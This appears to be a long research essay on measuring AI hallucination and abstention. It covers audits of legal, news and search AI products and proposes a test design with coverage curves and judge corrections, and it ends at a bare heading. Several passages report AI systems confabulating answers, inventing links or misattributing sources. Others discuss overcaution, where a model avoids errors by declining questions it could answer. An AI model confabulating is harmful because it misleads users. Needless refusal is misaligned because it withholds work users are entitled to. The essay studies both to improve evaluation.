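A personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), reports how often several models failed to admit it when they could not answer a question correctly. As of June 2026, the rates were 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

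According to the post's subtitle, GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2. That is true of this rate, but the rate leaves out the questions each model got right, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily give three times as many wrong answers. For example, if GPT-5.5 answered 60% of the questions correctly and GLM-5.2 answered 20%, wrong answers would make up about 34% of all GPT-5.5's replies and 22% of all GLM-5.2's, a ratio of about 1.5.

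The same definition could make search look harmful when it isn't. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions twice.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| With search | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

With search, the model gives fewer than half as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 60%. This is because it can now correctly answer most of the questions on which it used to abstain, and it guesses slightly more often on the few that remain. In the same 200 replies, search therefore reduces hallucination as measured by the number of wrong answers but increases it as measured by the AA-Omniscience rate.

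## Audits of search and research products in use

Benchmarks such as HalluHard test models under conditions that researchers control. Most people use finished products, in which a company has chosen the documents, the search method, the hidden instructions and when to give no answer. Auditors can't inspect these choices, but they can question the product and check its replies. They rarely test an unaided model alongside it, though a study of legal research tools did.

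### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal publishers have advertised retrieval as a way to nearly eliminate hallucination. In early 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in one of the company's products. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims on three products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without search. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the results apply to the products as they were then.

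The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance, which prevented them from choosing questions they knew would cause errors. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 depended on the court or the date, 22 had a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. People with legal training graded the replies by hand. A reply counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

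| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4, unaided | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Practical Law all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Practical Law did so mainly by answering fewer questions. When Practical Law and Westlaw gave complete answers, they were wrong almost as often as GPT-4. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4 on the questions it answered.

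The pattern was the same on the 30 simple factual questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 17, and each of the three products hallucinated on between one and five. However, each product gave incomplete replies to between 14 and 24 of the questions, so much of the improvement came from not answering.

The comparison may also overstate the products' advantage. To make GPT-4's answers resemble those of the products, the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and to cite cases, which it could do only from memory. The instruction not to hedge discourages abstention. The products also have their own models and instructions, and only Westlaw's appears to run on GPT-4, so the differences in the table can't be credited to retrieval alone. GPT-4's baseline hallucination rate also depends on the questions. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*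 (2026), an earlier Stanford study found a rate of 58% for unaided GPT-4.

### False premises, divided courts and changed law

Magesh and colleagues also give results for each type of question. The table shows how many replies were hallucinated.

| Questions | Number | GPT-4, unaided | Lexis+ AI | Practical Law | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 22 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Courts disagree | 19 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
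| Law recently changed | 11 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Local court rules | 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Supreme Court rulings, 2000–2019 | 30 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

Retrieval seems to have helped most when the answer depended on a particular court or a recent change. US federal appeals courts are divided into circuits, which can reach opposite conclusions on the same point of law. GPT-4 hallucinated on 12 of the 19 questions about such splits, and Lexis+ AI on three. Practical Law made seven errors but gave only eight complete answers, so the error count understates the problem.

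Each of these questions names the circuit, so none is ambiguous. They resemble "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?", for which a search may return pages on both the country and the U.S. state, but only those on the country are relevant. Leaving out the circuit would test whether a tool detects that the answer depends on it.

One question about changed law was when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The US Supreme Court abandoned that standard in 2022, but Practical Law described it as current. It cited three articles that all discuss the reversal, so its answer contradicted retrieved evidence that settled the question.

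Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake when asked about claims of retaliation for taking medical leave. It replied that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled the standard of proof for causation, and cited rulings on both sides. But a recent decision controlled the issue, and the contrary rulings were older and came from lower courts. Because one legal source can overrule another, a system has to identify which one controls, and reporting that sources disagree is not always the cautious choice.

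Retrieval showed no advantage on questions with a false premise. One question was a request for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached solar panels. GPT-4 hallucinated on two of the 22 questions, Lexis+ AI on four and Westlaw on five. Practical Law hallucinated on one but gave incomplete replies to 20. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

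Two of these questions concerned a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. GPT-4 got both right and Lexis+ AI got both wrong. When asked for the judge's notable opinions, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. Magesh and colleagues think the search probably matched the invented name to the plaintiff, William Luther.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests. No later audit found so far repeats the comparison with an unaided model. HalluHard's legal results, from newer general-purpose models, were mixed.

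### False stories from China, Iran and Russia

False premises also reach users through propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that the governments of China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

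In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots, all with web access, and to four search engines. They also collected the AI summaries that three of the search engines show above their links. NPR compared the central claims of each reply with NewsGuard's fact-checks, so the test measured whether the claims were true rather than whether sources supported them.

A reply counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did only some of these counted as muddled, and one that did none counted as a complete failure. A page of search links failed if its only relevant results repeated the false story.

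*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while search links failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The standard for links was lenient, since one sound result was enough to pass even if a user might click on a false one.

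The ranking depends on leaving out the muddled replies. If they counted as failures, the chatbots' failure rate would be about 25%, higher than the search links' rate. But a page that mixes true and false links is muddled in much the same way, so excluding muddled replies seems fairer.

Most of the 62 AI summaries debunked the stories, but the summaries left them unchallenged more often than the search links did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and mostly did not debunk the stories. The totals imply that Bing produced between nine and 14 summaries, too few for a reliable rate. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the replies counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

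Two replies show how much it matters how a system handles its sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than from audited data. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video impersonating it. Meta AI said that it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph. If it took the attribution from one of those websites, it misjudged a source, as in the hot dog story.

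### When chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard's earlier audits allow a rough comparison of chatbots before and after they gained web access. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% a year later. As they began to consult the live web over that period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero.

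If all the remaining replies rejected the false claim, the share of replies that did so rose from 51% to 65%. The 31-point drop in abstentions would then consist of a 17-point rise in falsehoods and a 14-point rise in corrections. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, right answers usually rose by more than wrong ones. NewsGuard's figures can't isolate the effect of search, because the models and the false claims also changed during the year. Not every chatbot got worse, as Euronews (2025) reports that Mistral's rate was 37% in both years.

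Other audits have produced very different figures. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), only 5% of chatbot replies repeated Russian disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, usually with a warning. The paper attributes the failures mainly to topics with little reliable coverage. On such topics the evidence is insufficient, and the few documents a search can find may all be false.

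Audits also differ in how they count abstention. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attribute most of the gap to refusals on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The failure rates are therefore a poor measure of how often the chatbots make things up.

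### Google's AI Overviews

Google describes its AI Overviews as less prone to hallucination than other language-model products because they draw on web results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested whether the cited pages support what the overviews contain. Of 55,393 trending searches submitted from a US location in March and April 2026, 7,583 produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages its overview cited.

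| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, exactly or in broader terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) |

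About one claim in nine was unsupported. An overview contains 13 claims on average, and 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

The true rate may be lower, because the researchers could not check social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the cited links. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures were another problem, since they had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page. Errors by the grading model are a smaller concern, because its labels matched those of human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled claims.

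The audit checked whether cited pages supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The claim that Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS may well be true, even though no cited page mentions it, and a false claim copied from a cited page would pass. The credibility of the cited sites also had little relation to how well they supported the claims, so better sources alone would not solve the problem.

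The label behind the 1.4% applies whenever two cited pages conflict on a claim, so an overview that gave both dates for *Good Grief* might receive it too. The figure therefore does not measure how often overviews mishandle conflicting sources. The audit also did not score how overviews handle ambiguous searches. One of the trending searches was "marion county", the name of counties in many US states, and an overview about any one of them could earn full marks for support.

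Google also decides when to show an overview. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but only 7.5% of searches about politics. Google says it shows overviews when it has high confidence in their quality and limits them on sensitive or fast-changing topics. Withholding an overview is a form of abstention, so the 11% rate covers only searches Google chose to answer.

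*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a later audit of medical searches, found that citations supported only 47.1% of the statements that could be checked against them. It also found that 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. Xu and colleagues had found 94.8% support for health claims, though from only 74 overviews. They also divided sentences into single facts and accepted support from any page the overview cited, while the medical audit used a different grading model and compared each statement with its own citations. In the medical audit, a statement with three facts could therefore fail because one was unsupported, or because the supporting page was cited for a different sentence.

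### An early test of news citations

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a March 2025 test that is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

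The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer, and some invented links. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. The tested products included Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results don't describe current performance.

Each question had one right answer, but a tool could still lack the evidence to answer it because some of the publishers blocked the companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search. A tool that couldn't reach an article should have reported this, even though a person could easily have found the article with Google.

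### What the missing baseline hides

The main audits differ in what they compared and how they scored it.

| Audit | Unaided model? | Ambiguous or contested questions? | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Yes, GPT-4 | 22 with false premises; courts disagreed on 19 others, but each named its court | Truth and support |
| NPR | No | All about false stories, half of them with a false premise | Truth |
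| Xu and colleagues | No | Some, but not selected or scored separately | Support |
| Columbia Journalism Review | No | No, though some sources were out of reach | Truth |

An audit that doesn't test an unaided model can measure the error rate with retrieval, but it can't show whether retrieval raised or lowered that rate. The chatbots in NPR's audit failed to challenge 7% of the false stories. If they had failed on 2% with search turned off, search would have done harm, and if they had failed on 30%, it would have helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues could not have included an unaided model, because they scored answers only on whether their sources supported them.

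NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search links. This comparison may matter more to users because they choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether search makes a chatbot's own answers more reliable.

Audits also cover parts of a product that laboratory tests usually leave out, such as how it selects sources and handles citations. In experiments with planted falsehoods, researchers decide how many false documents a model receives. NPR's test used stories that real propagandists had spread, and left each product to find and rank its own sources. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product removes citations to overruled cases after it has written the answer. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad law makes it harder for them to see when an answer relies on it.

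Products can also change in response to an audit. Bing no longer generates AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google has updated some of its replies. Repeating the same questions could therefore show an improvement even if the products handled new false stories no better than before.

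## How to test for confabulation on edge cases

A good test needs an unaided baseline, unsettled questions and scoring that counts false answers separately from abstentions. Researchers have built most of these parts, but none of the studies described so far combines them all.

### Three arms and five states of the evidence

The test runs one model on the same set of questions under three conditions. In the unaided condition, the model receives only the question. In the fixed-document condition, it also receives passages that the researchers chose. In the own-search condition, it has a search tool and decides what to look for. Comparing the unaided and fixed-document conditions shows how the passages affect the answers. Comparing the fixed-document and own-search conditions shows whether the model's own searching improves or worsens them.

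The researchers then vary what the passages contain. The first four states below use the question "When was Tbilisi founded?", and the fifth uses "What is the capital of Georgia?"

| State of the evidence | Passages | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | One history gives the year | Gives that year |
| Insufficient | Histories of Tbilisi that don't mention its founding | Says that they don't cover it, or gives the year if the model knows it |
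| Disagreeing | Two histories give different years | Gives both years with their sources |
| False | One history gives an altered year | Questions the year, if the model has any reason to doubt it |
| Several valid answers | A page on each Georgia | Gives both capitals and matches each to its Georgia |

Everything else about the passages should stay the same across versions. Setiawan gave the model five passages in every version and shuffled their order, so that neither length nor position could explain a change in its answers. But each question had only one or two supporting passages, so copies of them filled the remaining places in the supportive version. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that models treat repetition as evidence, so copies make poor filler. A cleaner design would use one informative passage and four neutral ones on the same topic, replacing a neutral passage with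 a second informative one only when the sources have to disagree or the question has two answers.

Some questions can't be tested in every evidence state. Setiawan could plant a believable false answer for only about half of the questions, and those were easier than the rest. With supportive passages, the models scored 22.6 points higher on them in one dataset and 10.7 in the other. A comparison between two states should therefore use only questions available in both, as Setiawan's comparison of missing and misleading passages did.

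The wording of questions needs the same control. *OverSearchQA* matched different questions for length and topic, but *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) goes further by writing three versions of each question. One version has a single correct answer. Another has several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the versions and annotators checked them, discarding all three if any failed, which left 539 sets. The annotators had to edit many of the ambiguous questions by hand because GPT-5's drafts weren't ambiguous enough.

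Researchers can't choose what the own-search arm finds on the live web. They can save every page the model retrieves and label the state of the evidence afterwards, or they can limit the model to a closed collection of only the planted documents. The closed collection allows a fair comparison with the fixed-document arm, while the live web is closer to what users experience. Running both would be worthwhile because Xie and colleagues found less abstention with the web than with Wikipedia.

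### Equal permission to abstain, and a record of prior knowledge

Every arm should get the same instructions. Otherwise, as in Fasolino's comparison, nobody can tell how much of a difference comes from the passages and how much from the instructions. The prompt might tell the model to use its own knowledge and any documents it has, to say so if these don't settle the question, and to answer each reading if the question has more than one. A second run without these instructions would show how the model behaves by default.

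The researchers also need to test what the model can answer without documents. They could ask each question ten times and tell the model to give its best guess, since a model that may abstain can decline questions it could answer. If nearly all ten answers are right, the model has learned the fact, and if none are, it hasn't. For the question about Georgia, they would ask for the capital of the country and of the state separately. The results show whether a right answer to a question with insufficient passages came from memory or luck, and whether a false passage overrode a fact the model had learned or supplied an answer it lacked.

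### Six outcomes, and the scores that merge them

Replies can then fall into six groups, and the table shows how three common scores would treat each one. The abstention score is the share of unsettled questions on which the model abstains, and the faithfulness score is the share of replies that the supplied sources support.

| Outcome | Example | Accuracy | Abstention | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
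| Right | "Tbilisi", for the country | Pass | Not counted | Pass |
| Incomplete but true | "Atlanta is the capital of the US state", when the question was open | Depends on the answer key | Fail | Pass |
| Suitably qualified or abstaining | "Atlanta or Tbilisi, depending on which Georgia you mean" | Often fail | Pass | Pass |
| Needless abstention | "I don't know", when a passage names the capital | Fail | Not counted | Pass or not counted |
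| Faithful to a false source | The altered founding year | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Confabulated | A founding year that the model neither knew nor read | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a careful "the sources disagree" from an invented date, and faithfulness doesn't distinguish a right answer from a falsehood copied from a source. The abstention score counts a true but partial answer the same way as a confabulation, and it doesn't measure needless abstention because it covers only unsettled questions. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on this score because the models they tested seldom abstained needlessly, but that may not hold for a model trained to be cautious.

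Some studies label outcomes separately and then merge them. In *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, an LLM judge labels each reply as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the researchers then combine correct answers and abstentions into one class. This grouping suits a detector of false claims, but it would give a perfect score to a system that never answers.

To sort a reply, a grader first checks whether it commits to a definite answer. If it doesn't, the abstention is suitable if the question was unanswerable and needless otherwise. If it does, the grader compares the answer with a list of valid ones. A wrong answer is faithful to a false source if a retrieved passage states it and no other retrieved passage contradicts it. A wrong answer with no source is a confabulation, unless the model only miscalculated from sound evidence. Stating one of two disputed years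 as settled is also a confabulation, even though one history gives that year.

The grader should also record the form an abstention takes. The rubric in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reply as abstaining if it answers every reading of an ambiguous question. If the question is "What is the capital of Georgia?", "I don't know" and "Atlanta or Tbilisi" would score the same, though only the second helps the user. If the reply is just "Atlanta", the grader should also note that it assumes the US state without saying so.

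### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical test has 100 answerable questions and 100 unsettled ones, and uses no false documents. To keep the scoring simple, every unsettled question asks for a fact that nobody knows, such as the population of Tbilisi on the day it was founded, so any definite answer is unsupported.

| | Unaided | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 50 | 80 |
| Answerable: wrong | 20 | 12 |
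| Answerable: abstained | 30 | 8 |
| Unsettled: suitably abstained | 60 | 45 |
| Unsettled: definite answer | 40 | 55 |
| Total correct | 110 | 125 |
| Total unsupported answers | 60 | 67 |
| Unsupported, as a share of answers given | 55% | 46% |

With retrieval, the system gives more correct replies in total, 125 to 110, but also more unsupported answers, 67 to 60. Those unsupported answers are a smaller share of the answers it gives, because it answers many more questions. Retrieval therefore increases confabulation if measured by the number of unsupported answers, but reduces it if measured by their share of answers given.

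The choice between the two systems depends on the penalty for an unsupported answer. If a correct reply earns one point and an unsupported answer loses λ points, the unaided model scores 110 − 60λ and the retrieval-grounded one scores 125 − 67λ. The retrieval-grounded model scores higher until λ reaches 15/7, or about 2.1, where the two are equal, and the unaided model scores higher beyond that.

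The overall result also depends on the mix of questions. Half the questions in this test are unsettled, probably far more than in ordinary use. At the same rates, if 100 of 1,000 questions were unsettled, the unaided model would give 220 unsupported answers and the model with retrieval would give 163. Retrieval leads to more unsupported answers only if more than about 35% of the questions are unsettled. A report should therefore give separate results for settled and unsettled questions, so readers can apply the mix they expect.

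### The case against rewarding abstention too heavily

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would earn 100 points in this example, one for each unsettled question, and would never lose any. It would beat the retrieval-grounded system whenever the penalty for an unsupported answer exceeded about 0.37 points. At the penalty of 2.1 points, where the ranking flips, both real systems score below zero. Comparing them would be of little use because the best strategy under that scoring is to never answer.

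One remedy is to give abstentions no points, as the threshold rule does, so that always abstaining scores zero. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the retrieval system scores 80 − 67 = 13 and the unaided model scores 50 − 60 = −10. The unaided model ranks higher only if the penalty exceeds about 4.3 points. A test with ambiguous questions should still credit replies that cover every reading.

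In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. They compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence and with a baseline that always abstains. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the component released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, it also beat the filter but scored below always abstaining, so without that baseline the result would have looked like another success.

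A model can also appear to have good judgement because it is reluctant to answer any question. Of the three small models that Setiawan tested, Phi-4-mini answered the fewest questions when the passages were misleading. But it also answered the fewest when the passages were supportive, at 61.6%, compared with 71.6% for Llama and 69.3% for Qwen. After Setiawan adjusted for this, the models had similar results, and each failed on about half of the questions with misleading passages.

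Training that rewards abstention may produce a model whose level of caution can't be adjusted afterwards. TruthRL is a training method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained models with different rewards for abstaining and found that the share of questions the models answered barely changed. One such model could not serve both a hospital and a quiz app, because they would want different levels of caution.

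### Coverage curves

Systems differ in how often they answer, so a fair test has to compare them at the same answer rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine a cautious model that attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bolder model that attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the cautious model gets 0.05% wrong and 4.95% right, while the bolder model gets 8% wrong and 72% right. Neither the error rate nor the accuracy shows which model abstains better, because the bolder model might also be 99% correct on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

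A coverage curve makes the comparison possible. The researchers make the model answer every question, rank the answers by confidence and withhold the least confident ones first. At each cut-off they calculate

coverage = answers given / all questions

risk = wrong answers / answers given

If the 50 most confident answers to 200 questions include five errors, the curve passes through the point at 25% coverage and 10% risk. A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarizes risk across all coverage levels.

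In the worked example, the unaided model has 55% coverage and 55% risk, while the retrieval system has 73.5% coverage and 46% risk. To match their coverage, the researchers would withhold the retrieval system's 37 least confident answers. If 30 of those were unsupported, 37 of the remaining 110 answers would be unsupported, and the system's risk would fall to 34%. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were supported, the risk would stay at about 46%. A risk-coverage curve therefore measures whether the system's confidence separates supported answers from unsupported ones, as well as how many of each it gives.

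Zhang and colleagues separate the ability to answer correctly from the ability to choose when to abstain. They compared TruthRL with the same starting models, filtering the starting models' answers by confidence so that both answered the same share of questions. With a strong measure of confidence, 84.6% of the answers withheld by the filter were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL, so training had not made the models better at choosing when to abstain. TruthRL's lower risk came from answering more questions correctly. The same analysis would be useful for retrieval, because retrieval-grounded systems in several of the studies described earlier gave fewer false answers largely by declining more questions.

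Unsettled questions set a minimum for the area under the curve. If half the questions have no supportable answer, even a system with perfect judgement reaches a risk of 50% when it has to answer everything, and the area under its curve is about 0.15. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a measure that subtracts the area under this ideal curve, so a system doesn't look worse merely because its test contained more unanswerable questions.

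### Semantic entropy

Ranking answers requires a measure of confidence. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. They sampled ten answers and used a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. The semantic entropy is then

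SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of group k. The simplest version uses the share of sampled answers in each group. If six answers name one protein, three a second and one a third, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten agree, it is zero, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, gave a right answer a better confidence score than a wrong one 79% of the time. A version that compared only wording did so 69% of the time. The grouping can fail over small differences. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, where the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so reported uncertainty where there was none.

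On unsettled questions the method has more serious problems, as these invented samples show.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong protein every time | 0 | A consistent error |
| "Atlanta" every time | 0 | An unstated assumption |
| "Atlanta" five times, "Tbilisi" five times | 0.69 | Both answers are valid |
| "Atlanta or Tbilisi, depending on which Georgia" every time | 0 | Nothing, since the reply is sound |

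*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous samples in some datasets are wrong. Semantic entropy misses these consistent errors, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, so a test that counts them as confabulations can't rely on it alone.

*Why Don't You Know?* measured how ambiguity affects 16 measures of confidence, including semantic entropy, across five models. On a scale where 0 means random ranking and 1 means ideal ranking, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one answer. It fell to 0.43 when several answers were acceptable, because the correct answers varied, which made the models look uncertain. It scored 0.44 when the researchers mixed underspecified questions with single-answer ones. The models almost never asked for clarification, and mostly picked one reading and kept to it, so they looked confident.

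Retrieval might make this worse, although there is little direct evidence. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages accompanying their questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors from uncertainty, but left retrieval to future work. If all ten samples use the same false passage, they will probably agree, and the entropy will be low. In the own-search arm, the model should therefore run a new search for each sample, so that the entropy also reflects differences in what it finds.

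### How many questions a test needs

Since every arm answers the same questions, the analysis should compare the replies question by question. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the questions on which two arms differ. If only the first arm confabulates on b questions and only the second on c, the test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c), and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

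In the worked example, definite answers to unsettled questions rose from 40 to 55. Retrieval might have turned 20 abstentions into definite answers and five definite answers into abstentions. The statistic would then be 15/√25 = 3.0, which is clearly significant. If retrieval had instead turned 40 abstentions into definite answers and 25 definite answers into abstentions, the totals would be the same, but the statistic would be only 15/√65, or about 1.9. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper publishes only the totals.

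The same reasoning gives the size of the test. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of questions is about

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of questions on which the arms differ and δ is the difference to detect. This rearranges a formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026). If the arms differ on a quarter of the questions, detecting a 15-point change takes about 90 questions. The overall gap in unsupported answers, 67 against 60 out of 200, is only 3.5 points and would take about 1,600.

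By this standard, OverSearchQA is too small to settle whether Wikipedia search reduces abstention in a single model. If search changed whether the model abstained on 15% of the unanswerable questions, detecting a 2.5-point fall in abstention would take about 1,900 such questions, and OverSearchQA has 594. Testing several models adds only some evidence because they all answer the same questions.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns of a common mistake in calculating how many questions a test needs. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results, a paired test needs 1,028 questions. Several widely used calculators give a figure for unpaired tests, and a user who applies the usual adjustment for pairing to that figure gets 515. Pairing is still well worth doing, because on a public leaderboard the correct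 paired calculation typically required less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends two other refinements. The first is to group related questions in the analysis, such as the five evidence states for one fact, because treating them as independent can make the margin of error look three times too small. The second is to ask each question several times and average the scores. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. This should help a good deal, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that chance variation between answers is typically larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. McNemar's test does not apply to averaged scores, so the researchers would compare the averages for each question instead.

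With three arms and five states, some differences will look significant by chance. Terven and colleagues guarded against this by choosing five comparisons before the test and using stricter 99% confidence intervals for them.

### Checking the LLM judge

A large test needs an LLM judge, and the judge's mistakes can create or hide a difference between arms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with two error measures. For abstention, sensitivity is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly marks as not abstaining. The corrected rate is

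(judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The researchers estimate both measures by having people label a sample of replies.

Each arm needs its own sample. In the worked example, the true abstention rates on unsettled questions are 60% unaided and 45% with retrieval. Suppose the judge's specificity is 95% in both arms, but its sensitivity is 95% for the short unaided replies and 80% for the longer ones with sources. The measured rates would then be 59% and 39%, a gap of 20 points instead of 15. The formula recovers the true rates if it uses each arm's own sensitivity and specificity. If the researchers apply the unaided arm's values to both, the corrected rates are 60% and 37.5%, and the gap of 22.5 points is further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

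Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. On biology questions, the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than another's. A comparison that used the same error measures for both models favored the wrong one with high confidence.

Judges seem especially likely to misgrade the kinds of reply that suit unsettled questions. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the judge, GPT-5 mini, accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the answers that people had marked correct, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The judge in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) read some direct answers as abstentions and missed replies that rejected a question's premise with a bare denial. These errors nearly cancelled overall (the judge counted 44% of replies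 as abstentions and people counted 46%), but they might not cancel within each arm of a comparison.

An LLM judge can agree closely with people overall and still distort the comparison between arms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which such a judge favours long answers and so hides the benefit of a prompt that produces clearer, shorter ones. Retrieval often makes answers longer, so the same bias could affect this test. The people who label the sample should therefore see randomly selected replies from each arm, without the judge's verdict or the name of the arm. They may still guess the arm from the citations, which the researchers could remove when the label doesn't depend on them.

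### Questions that annotators dispute

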